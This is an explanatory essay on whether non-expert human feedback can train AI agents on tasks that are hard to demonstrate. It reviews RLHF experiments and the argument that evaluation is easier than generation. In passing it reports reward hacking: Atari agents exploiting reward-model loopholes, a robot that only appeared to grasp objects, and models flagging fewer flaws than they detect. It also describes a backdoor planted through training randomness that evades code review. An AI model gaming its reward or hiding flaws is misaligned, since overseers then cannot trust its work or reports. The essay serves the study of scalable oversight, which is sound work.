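# Can Feedback from Non-Experts Teach AI Agents Tasks That Are Hard to Demonstrate?

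## Teaching an agent by judging what it does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a measure of success that a programmer writes down. Researchers had tried versions of the idea on small problems for years before a team from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to deep neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's choices between short video clips. Developers have since used the same basic method to steer large language models. The 2017 team also hoped that ordinary users could teach a machine to do things that they cannot do themselves, and that hope depends on several separate claims.

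The Hopper, a simulated robot, is a useful example for learning the vocabulary. It moves in two dimensions and has a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot, connected by three hinges. According to the *Hopper* documentation from Gymnasium, a library of simulated test environments, the robot's controller receives eleven numbers at each step: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It then outputs three numbers, the torques to apply at the hinges. There are 125 steps per simulated second.

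The *agent* is the system that takes these actions. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the eleven numbers into three torques. A *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and *reinforcement learning* uses trial and error to seek a high total reward. As the agent acts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximise $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

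The Hopper's standard reward function is short:

$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

The 1 rewards staying upright, $v_t$ is the forward speed of the torso, and the last term is a small penalty for large torques $a_t$. An attempt ends early if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The formula has no term for hopping, so the agent has to discover it.

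### Three ways to convey a goal

Suppose someone wants the Hopper to do a backflip instead. The standard reward is useless for this, and the tilt rule would end the attempt once the Hopper tilted about 11 degrees.

One option is to write a new reward function. Staff at OpenAI spent two hours on it and printed the result in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper. In ordinary notation it reads

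$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $p$ is the sum over the hinges of torque times hinge velocity, and $b$ is the speed at which the robot slides backwards. The agent did learn to flip, less elegantly (by OpenAI's own account) than an agent that learned from a person's judgements. The formula gives a fair idea of what makes a task *hard to specify*. Each coefficient is a guess about what a good backflip consists of, and no term refers to landing. Household tasks are worse. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings. A designer can try a simple approximation, but the agent will often find behaviour that scores well on it and that nobody wanted.

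Another option is to show the agent how to do the task. *Imitation learning* trains a policy on recorded demonstrations, most simply by making it copy the action the person took in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the demonstrations to estimate which reward function the person was pursuing, then trains the agent on that function. Both need somebody who can do the task with the agent's body. To demonstrate a backflip on the Hopper directly, a person would have to choose three torques 125 times a second. The 2017 paper was referring to tasks like this, which are *hard to demonstrate*, when it mentioned robots with many joints and a shape very unlike a human one.

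When a task is too hard to demonstrate, a person can instead judge the agent's attempts at it. In the 2017 method a person, the *rater*, watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. It then supplies a reward at every step of training, including the great majority that nobody watched. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what the agent should achieve, which the rater judges, from how to achieve it. The Hopper learned its backflip this way from about 900 comparisons. The rater only had to see whether the robot completed the flip, and didn't need to know which push at which moment would bring it round, as a demonstrator would. The field calls this difficulty credit assignment.

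However, raters can judge only what the video shows. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks, since torque is not visible. They also removed the rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls, because ending early gives away part of the goal and they wanted the agent to learn the whole goal from the judgements.

Whether a task is hard to specify, hard to demonstrate or hard to judge are separate questions, and most combinations occur. Moving the Hopper to the right is easy to specify and judge but hard to demonstrate. Most adults can demonstrate scrambling an egg and judge the result, but they could not write the reward function. Many people could summarise a long book, but a rater who has not read it will struggle to say whether the summary is accurate. The case for teaching by judgement is strongest when a task is hard to specify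 and demonstrate but easy to judge, and the backflip fits that description almost perfectly.

### Four requirements

Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for a method that would work without a well-specified reward function. It should handle tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, allow non-experts to teach the agent, scale to large problems, and need little feedback from users.

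"Non-expert" can mean two things. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the same work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) speak of people with no technical experience, which suggests people who cannot program or train a network. The term can also mean a rater who lacks the skill or knowledge the task demands. The difference hardly matters for the Hopper, since nobody is an expert at making a robot hop by controlling its torques and anybody can see which robot got further. It matters a great deal for a medical question, because a doctor who has never written code is a non-expert only in the first sense. The second meaning is the one that makes the 2017 proposal ambitious, and "non-expert rater" will have that meaning from here on.

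It is also hard to solve large problems with little feedback. If a person's judgments served directly as the reward, that person would have to watch everything the agent did. Christiano and colleagues considered this impractical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and wanted to cut the feedback required by several orders of magnitude.

### Two meanings of "large"

So in 2017 a large problem was one in which the agent needed far more experience than a person could watch. In the Atari experiments, each agent trained for 50 million steps at about 15 steps per second of play, or roughly 930 hours (39 days). The raters compared 5,500 pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long, so they watched about five hours of footage, a little over half of one per cent of the total. (Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the conference abstract; the current text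 of the paper has "less than 1%", which fits the Atari runs better.) Each clip takes only a few seconds to judge, and the difficulty is entirely in their number. The reward model addresses this by extending a small sample of judgements to the rest of the agent's experience.

A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described a related problem called *scalable oversight*. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's owner wants a result that would still please a user who had spent a few hours inspecting it, but nobody can spend that long on every training attempt. Training therefore has to rely on signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug does well on those. Even a single correct judgement takes hours here, but anyone who puts in the time can make it. One remedy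 the paper suggests is to learn a predictor from a few thorough inspections.

Later work used "scalable oversight" for a harder problem. Leike and colleagues wanted eventually to reach domains too complex for people to evaluate directly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task calls for. Raters may be unable to judge the output of such systems, even with an extra hour. The contractors of 2017 could not do the task but could tell good attempts from bad ones, whereas the non-experts Bowman and colleagues describe cannot reliably do either without assistance.

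More recent writers tend to list the two difficulties together. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, names the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names agents that act faster than anyone can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. A reward model helps when raters judge each clip correctly but there are too many clips, because it extends their judgements to the rest. If raters cannot judge the clips, it extends their mistakes instead, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind only teaches it those mistakes more precisely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this among the method's fundamental difficulties, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

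The quantity of output that people must judge also remained a problem after 2017. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of this output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, but the concern does not depend much on the exact figures. Judging a sample of an agent's output can be enough to train it, but a sample is not enough when all of the output goes into use and somebody has to answer for it.

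### The argument in five premises

The 2017 proposal is easiest to understand as an argument that feedback from non-experts can teach agents tasks that are hard to demonstrate. The argument depends on five premises.

1. *People can recognise good performance of some tasks that they cannot demonstrate.* Leike and colleagues assume something broader, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The argument can do with less, provided that the tasks in question include some that matter.

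2. *A training method can turn these judgements cheaply into a training signal.* This is a claim about the reward model. It has to predict, from a modest number of comparisons, how people would judge behaviour that none of them has seen.

3. *People without expertise judge well enough.* Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey of ways to teach agents, observe that a trainer who gives feedback need not be an expert at performing the task and only has to judge it accurately. That "only" can hide a good deal. OpenAI conceded in its post that the method does no better than the rater's intuition about what looks correct. Nor is the famous backflip evidence about non-experts, because the authors of the paper supplied the comparisons for it themselves.

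4. *Their judgements remain good enough when the task is long or the output is big.* Both meanings of "large" come in here. For one-second clips of a robot this premise has almost no work to do, and for a research project it has most of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the main proposals for helping raters with research tasks that lack a crisp standard of success, and finds it unclear whether they work.

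5. *Training for approval produces good work, and not merely work that looks good.* None of the four requirements mentions this, although the 2017 team had already met the problem in a robot that learned only to appear to grasp an object.

If the second premise failed, the developer would easily notice, because the feedback would be expensive or the agent would learn nothing. Poor judgement by non-experts is harder to notice, but the developer can check for it by asking experts to score the same work, if there are experts who can. The fifth premise is difficult to check because raters will approve of an agent that has only learned to look good, and their records will show a success.

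## What makes a task hard to demonstrate

A task is hard to demonstrate when the available people cannot do it well enough for an agent to learn from their example. The first premise matters only for these tasks, and there are fewer of them than one might expect. Better equipment or a different demonstrator removes some of the causes.

### Four causes

Christiano and colleagues were thinking of bodies like the Hopper's, which nobody can control well by hand. The problem is milder for robots with arms, because a person can guide the arm through the movement by hand or steer it from a distance (teleoperation). Software can also translate a video of a person's hands into movements for the robot. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) compared translated movements with teleoperated ones on 11 tasks.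 Viewers who did not know which was which preferred the translated ones about 70% of the time. They judged how reasonable and stable the movements looked, so it remains open whether a robot would learn more from the translated ones.

Sometimes the person has suitable controls but lacks the skill. Most people can press piano keys, but an agent that copied them would learn to play badly. Hiring a pianist solves this, which is why the definition refers to the available people.

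Time can also make a task hard to demonstrate. Someone who can do a task once may be unwilling to do it a thousand times, and some work takes months to do even once. Physical effort is another obstacle. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people corrected a robot by moving it by hand, and another twelve answered questions about which behaviour they preferred. Those who moved the robot rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who answered questions. There was no evidence that the questions took more mental effort.

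Finally, no person can yet do some tasks, such as proving a conjecture that no mathematician has been able to prove. Hiring experts to demonstrate these tasks is therefore not an option. This case matters most for AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

### Four tasks compared

| Task | Hard to demonstrate? | Hard to specify? | Hard to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot backflip | Yes. Nobody can choose the torques by hand. | Yes. Two hours of formula-writing produced a clumsier flip. | No. A short clip is enough. |
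| Tidying a room | No, though it is harder through a robot's arms. | Yes. What counts as tidy depends on whose room it is. | Mostly no, but a glance will miss what is under the rug. |
| Short poem | No for a passable poem, yes for an excellent one. | Yes. | In part. Readers know which poem they prefer but disagree about which is better. |
| Long-term investment plan | Advisers can write one, but cannot show that it is good. | In part. Return and risk have formulas, and a family's needs do not. | Yes. The result arrives decades later and depends partly on luck. |

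Whether writing a poem is hard to demonstrate depends on how good the poem has to be. Most adults could write a four-line poem, and an agent that learned from enough of these poems would write at about the same level. The task becomes hard to demonstrate when a developer wants better poems than the available writers can produce. The developer then needs readers who can recognise good poems that they could not have written themselves.

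In the investment plan example, an agent has plenty to copy because financial advisers write such plans all the time, but nobody knows yet which plans were good. Comparisons do not solve this problem, since a rater can judge a plan only by how sensible it sounds today. Switching from comparisons to imitation does not solve it either, because people who cannot judge a kind of work cannot pick out good demonstrations of it.

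### What demonstrations are good for, and their ceiling

Demonstrations are most useful for showing an agent where to explore. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of careful moves before scoring any points. An untrained agent acts mostly at random, so it almost never completes the series. A rater who compares two clips of its play sees two failures, neither much better than the other, and the reward model learns almost nothing from the comparison. A recording of one good game shows the agent which parts of the game are worth exploring.

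Demonstrations also convey more information per hour than comparisons. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that an hour of feedback, or 750 comparisons, yields only a few hundred bits, since a choice between two clips conveys about one bit at most. Someone who plays for an hour at 15 steps a second records 54,000 choices of action. Most of these are routine, so the gap in information is smaller than the gap in counts, but it is probably still large.

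The weakness of demonstrations is easiest to see in the formula that a pure imitator minimises:

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\,\sim\,\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big]$$

Here $o$ is what the demonstrator saw, $a$ is the action they took, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action. The loss is lowest when the policy chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did, whether or not the action was good. If the demonstrator misses the ball one time in ten, the ideal imitator does too, and a real imitator usually does worse, because its small errors lead to situations the demonstrator never recorded. Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle do better, but it has to infer the demonstrator's goal from the same flawed play.

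Comparisons don't limit an agent to the rater's own skill, provided that the rater can recognise better play. The obvious plan is to start with demonstrations and then use comparisons to improve the agent further.

### Atari: the two combined

Ibarz and colleagues tried this plan on nine Atari games. For each game, an expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds, or roughly 12 to 84 minutes of play. One set of agents learned from these recordings alone, another from comparisons alone, and a third from both. The agents that learned from comparisons received up to 6,800 of them, about nine hours of a rater's time. In most runs the rater was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, which made it easy to run many experiments and to tell whether the reward model was right.

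These are approximate scores from seven of the games, with all 6,800 comparisons:

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
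| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

The tester was losing at Pong, but the agent learned to win almost every point. Ibarz and colleagues count Pong and Enduro as the games in which the agent surpassed human play. The agent also outscored the tester in Breakout, but its results varied a lot from run to run. In Enduro, where the tester drove poorly, the demonstrations made the agent worse. In the last four games, the agent stayed well below the tester, so the tester's skill did not limit it.

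Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent exploring on its own finds nothing it can learn from. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained on comparisons alone achieved nothing. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single recorded game, improved performance significantly. Across the experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

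According to the paper's abstract, comparisons in turn improved on pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and about 1,000 of them were enough. The clear exception was *Private Eye*, where comparisons made the agent perform much worse unless the researchers also added automatic ones that always ranked a clip from the tester above a clip from the agent's early attempts. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) develops a similar idea into a general method. It treats a demonstration as evidence that people prefer it to what the agent does, and it also lets people rank the demonstrations against each other.

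Some runs used real raters, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. They did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*, partly because they tried to guide the agent. They favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's own scoring doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. A recording of someone playing seems to be a much better way to show a route through a game than approving clips that look like progress along it.

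One advantage of comparisons over a fixed set of recordings is that raters can respond to what the agent is doing now. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on a finished reward model without further comparisons, the agent found loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward kept rising while its true score collapsed. When a rater kept providing comparisons during training, the agent did not exploit such loopholes for long.

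### Minecraft: hard to specify, easy to show

Atari games have scores, so an agent can learn to play them well without human judgement, but the tasks in the MineRL BASALT competitions have no built-in score. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning up a pair of animals in a village, and building a house that matches the village. Each team received a short description of every task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. People then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one, and a rating system turned thousands of these choices into scores.

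*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams used the ten hours of live human feedback that the rules allowed for training. The winning team labelled about 82,000 images to train a network to recognise what was in view, used imitation learning to teach the agent to navigate, and scripted most of the rest of its behaviour by hand. The runners-up relied on recorded demonstrations alone.

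The team in third place, NotYourRL, built a version of the Atari method but had no time to collect judgements. Instead, they generated comparisons by rule, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above a random player's, and later clips above earlier ones. Their reward model predicted these comparisons with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, yet the agent's behaviour did not visibly improve, and the team submitted an agent trained by imitation. Learning to tell a person's play from a random player's is easy, and probably taught the reward model little about what makes a good waterfall.

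The 2022 competition focused on using human feedback for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network. The organisers supplied over 600 hours of recordings and a network that OpenAI had already trained to play Minecraft from online videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports 3,049 usable judgements from 65 online workers. Two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17. The winning team scored 0.73, plain imitation −0.32, and random actions −1.35. The top three teams all used the recordings, and the winners added scripts and detectors for things like animals and flat ground. The two teams that set out to learn from comparisons scored −0.36 and −0.38, just below plain imitation.

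This is weak evidence against comparisons, because each team had only four days of computing on a single ageing graphics processor, and one of the two teams spent much of its effort connecting incompatible software. The results do show that a task can be hard to specify but easy to demonstrate. Any experienced player could build a scenic waterfall, though nobody could write a formula for one, and teams that wanted a good score had good reason to start from those recordings. The competition needed people to judge the entries, but the winning teams didn't need human judgements to train their agents.

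### Language models: examples first, then rankings

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI used both kinds of data to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into one that followed instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the imitating model to score well on it.

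The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, 73% of the time over answers from the largest model trained only on examples. People could demonstrate this task, as they had for thousands of prompts, but their rankings still helped. The contractors may have recognised better answers than they would have written. However, the rankings were added to the examples, so InstructGPT also had more human data, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

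A fairer test holds the amount of data fixed and varies the mix of examples and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, did this in over 1,000 training runs, using 100 to 20,000 items of data on four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following detailed instructions and school mathematics. Their method trained the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With fewer than 1,000 items, examples alone worked best. With more, the best mixtures had more comparisons than examples, often three to one. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 items, a quarter of them examples, worked about as well as training on 20,000 items, three quarters of them examples.

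Training on comparisons alone worked poorly in mathematics. The untrained model tended to answer with a word or a short phrase, and the training method penalises a model for departing far from its original behaviour, so the model hardly learned to work through a problem in steps. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on worked examples fixed this and raised performance by 15 to 20 per cent. The cause differs from the one in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in both cases a few demonstrations give the agent a starting point that comparisons can improve.

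These results are based on equal prices for examples and comparisons, but the prices usually differ. When Raghavendra and colleagues used another language model to produce their mathematics data, an example cost 0.23 cents and a comparison 0.11. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) simulated a range of price ratios and found the same general pattern, though the exact split mattered less as examples became more expensive. Both papers study text tasks that people can do, so they address how to save money but provide little evidence about tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

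In theory, learning to judge might also overtake imitation as data accumulates. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) summarises a theorem by Setlur and colleagues about problems that experts solve in many ways. With $n$ examples, an imitator's shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a system that learns to score candidate actions and picks the best, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes at least four times as much data for the imitator, but only twice as much for the scoring system. These rates apply when $n$ is large. With little data, the imitator may still be ahead, as it was in the runs with fewer than 1,000 items.

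### Where the argument needs its first premise

For tasks that people can demonstrate well, such as tidying a room or building a Minecraft house, the argument does not need the first premise. Comparisons may still be cheaper or less tiring, but a developer who distrusts them can use demonstrations instead.

Many other tasks are only partly demonstrable, meaning that people can show a passable version but the developer wants a better one. The premise is still necessary, but in a more modest form, because raters only have to recognise work somewhat better than their own. An agent that starts from demonstrations also gives raters attempts worth comparing. Most uses of language models belong in this group. Before anyone writes an example answer, the model has already learned by imitating an enormous amount of human writing.

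Nobody can show the agent even a bad backflip, so it has to learn from feedback alone. This works only if the Hopper's random movements happen to include some that look a little more like a flip than others. Otherwise, the rater has nothing to reward. When a task is hard to demonstrate and the agent is also unlikely to stumble on any part of it, a rater's good judgement is not enough to teach it.

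When no person can yet do a task, demonstrations can at best bring an agent up to the level of existing human work. Going further depends on raters recognising work better than anyone has produced. The closest thing to a test of this is the Atari agents that outplayed their demonstrator, but in most of those runs a program rated the agent using the game's score, and the demonstrator was not very good.

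## Is recognising good behaviour easier than producing it?

The first premise is a narrower form of what Leike and colleagues call Assumption 2, that for many tasks evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. In their paper, "easier" can mean taking less labour, less effort or fewer insights, and it can also be defined formally using computational complexity theory, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. A task can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. Checking a long column of figures takes labour but no insight, but finding the one false step in a short proof may take little labour and a rare insight. A developer can pay non-expert raters to work more hours, but they may still lack the insight a task requires.

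Assumption 2 compares how hard it is to judge behaviour with how hard it is to produce it. The first premise of the argument for non-expert feedback requires raters to judge well enough, in absolute terms, for a reward model to learn from them. This is more likely if judging is easier than doing, but it is not guaranteed. Most people could neither audit a bank nor run one, even though auditing is easier. Similarly, nobody can demonstrate the Hopper's backflip, so judging it is easier as long as someone can judge it at all, however poorly.

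Leike and colleagues name one exception, tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If an agent has to say whether a mushroom is poisonous, a rater who can tell whether "yes" is correct could have answered the question themselves, so judging is no easier than answering. They argue that judging becomes easier again once the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. If the agent points to white gills and a ring on the stem, a rater with a field guide can check both. This works when the rater can check the parts of the explanation and those parts together settle the question. It can fail when a wrong answer comes with a plausible explanation, or when a right answer has no explanation that a person could follow.

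### The analogy with computation

The formal version of Assumption 2 is easiest to see in a logic puzzle called satisfiability. The puzzle is a formula such as

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor x_9) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_4 \lor x_{30}) \land \dots$$

Each variable is either true or false, $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". The task is to choose values that make every bracket true. With 30 variables and 120 brackets of three entries each, checking a choice takes at most 360 lookups. A blind search may have to try all $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) choices, which takes 18 minutes at a million tries a second. With 60 variables, trying every choice at that rate takes more than 36,000 years, but checking one is still almost instant. Modern solvers avoid most of this search on many practical formulas, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

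Roughly speaking, a problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in the class P if a computer can also solve it that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a later essay about OpenAI's research plans, Jan Leike cites this belief as formal support for the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Factoring is the best-known practical case. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security relies on this.

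The analogy with P and NP gives only limited support to the idea that good behaviour is easier to recognise than to produce. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ means that some of these problems are hard to solve. It gives no reason to think that a task outside NP, such as writing a good investment plan, is easy to check.

The checker in these puzzles also has an exact test. A developer with such a test has little need for raters, because a program that runs it can serve as the reward function. Comparisons are most useful for tasks that are hard to specify, for which no such program exists. Someone who recognises a backflip is also applying some kind of test, but they could not write it down or prove it correct. So complexity theory supports Assumption 2 best for tasks that least need human judgement, and the evidence for other tasks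 has to come from experience.

### Checking that nothing is wrong

A single set of values that works is enough to show that a formula can be satisfied. To show that it cannot be, the obvious method is to rule out all 1.07 billion choices, and most complexity theorists suspect that some formulas have no short proof of this kind. Much of what people want from good work has the same form. "This program has no hidden flaw" is a claim about every possible flaw:

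$$\text{for all } f:\ \text{flaw } f \text{ is absent from the work } w$$

A reviewer who finds one flaw can reject the claim that an agent behaved well. Confirming the claim takes more than a single observation, because the reviewer has to search for flaws and may not know what to look for.

This explains why one part of reviewing is much easier than the rest. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, checking it is much easier than finding it. Recursive reward modelling, in which trained agents help people evaluate the next agent, relies on this. But confirming and fixing ten reported bugs only shows that the code had at least ten, and more may remain if the second model didn't search thoroughly.

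For some properties, producing an example is far easier than judging one. Anybody can write a program that halts, such as a single line that prints a word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. This limit matters less in practice, because nobody has to judge every possible program. A client who wants a program that halts can reject any they cannot follow and ask for a simpler one. This policy rejects some good programs, and it depends on the client noticing when they have not understood. It is much less safe when someone has designed the program to look simpler than it is.

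Cook's prime numbers can illustrate both sides of the dispute. Suppose Alice multiplies her two primes and gives a stranger only the product, claiming that it has exactly two prime factors. She can multiply them quickly, but nobody knows a practical way for the stranger to confirm her claim without factoring the number. If she also provides the primes, a computer can quickly test that both are prime and multiply them to check the product. How hard it is to judge her claim therefore depends on what evidence she provides.

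Leike's own counterexamples work similarly. Writing your signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data contains one. In each case the producer knows how the result was made and the judge does not. A rater who sees only an agent's finished output is often in the judge's position. That is a good reason to ask for the agent's working as well as its answer.

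### Evidence from sport, shops and peer review

Leike's essay argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most of ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. If these assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better than their competitors.

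These examples are real, but they are not a random sample of tasks. As Leike points out, a sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can follow it, so sports that are hard to judge do not attract large audiences. Sports also have rules and a scoreboard, which make winning easy to specify. People also prefer to delegate work whose results they can check, so their everyday experience of delegation is mostly of the easier cases.

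The shopping example also includes nutritional supplements, which are hard for buyers to evaluate. Leike observes that they often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, and that some are contaminated. Buyers cannot detect these problems without laboratory equipment, so they can only take the pills and see how they feel, and the market is full of poor products as a result. Smartphones and supplements are both much easier to buy than to make, but only smartphones reveal most of their faults in use. If raters judged supplements by how they felt after a week, a reward model would learn to predict that feeling.

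Academic research is closer to the tasks that developers hope to give AI systems. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours, about one eightieth of that. When separate committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

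If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, which is roughly the usual acceptance rate, the committees would agree on $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$ of them. The real committees agreed on 77%, which is about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. According to Leike, the people who rate answers for OpenAI agree with each other 70 to 80% of the time. If they choose between two answers, so that chance agreement is 50%, they are 40 to 60% of the way to perfect agreement. Twelve hours of reviewing therefore provide a real but fairly rough signal about a paper that took 1,000 hours to write.

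Agreement between two committees also doesn't establish that they are accurate, since both can miss the same error or share the same taste. Leike accordingly limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves, so the figures show that experts can judge expert work much faster than they can do it, but they give no evidence that non-experts could judge it. In a direct test, the same people would attempt a task and judge other attempts at it, and both their attempts and their judgments would be checked against a known correct answer.

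Delegation does not require perfect judgement, however. A reviewer who catches a third of the bad papers gives authors a reason to write fewer of them, and an auditor who catches some frauds deters others. Training can also tolerate some errors, because a reward model can average over many imperfect judgements if their errors are not systematic. But a modest chance of catching each flaw is not enough when missing one would be catastrophic. How much easier judging must be than doing therefore depends on how many errors the user can tolerate.

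### The dispute over alignment research

Leike defended the principle mainly to support a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. AI systems would produce most of the research, and people would evaluate it. He treats the examples from sport and peer review as strong evidence, though not proof, that alignment research is easy to evaluate. He also argues that if evaluating it were no easier than doing it, human researchers would struggle too. Anyone who solved alignment could not convince the others, so every developer would have to find a solution alone.

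That would be bad news, but it could still be true. Elsewhere in the essay, Leike says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. Experiments are easier to agree on because other researchers can repeat them. The principle may well hold for experimental work and fail for conceptual work, in which case the plan would work best for experiments, where it is least needed.

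The essay includes a serious caveat about work designed to mislead. Leike's example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers. Someone can plant one in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who does not know this could read the training code carefully and approve it. Programmers normally test a program by running it, but if it might contain an attack, someone has to review it first. Leike concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He mentions Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result: no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

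Even honest explanations do not always help. Suppose an AI system asserts that a large number is prime. One way to refute a false claim is to find a divisor, which can be extremely hard. Leike replies that the system can explain a statistical test instead. In the standard one, the Miller–Rabin test, if an odd number is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible trial values will show this. The chance that 20 random trials all fail to show it is then at most $(1/4)^{20}$, less than one in a trillion. A rater who understands this reasoning can accept the result without a proof.

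Evaluation is harder when a system is right for reasons it cannot explain in a form people can check. The essay discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes in detail and uses its predictions to design a drug, but cannot explain why the drug works. Clinical trials would catch immediate harm but miss side effects that develop very slowly, so people could not tell whether the drug was safe, even with the help of an equally capable assistant. Leike would throw out code that relies on such an unexplained prediction, whether or not it is correct. This is safe, but people may then have to use slower methods or do the work themselves. He doubts that the problem is widespread, partly because OpenAI had measured a surprisingly small gap between the flaws its models could detect and those they reported, although the gap did not shrink as the models grew.

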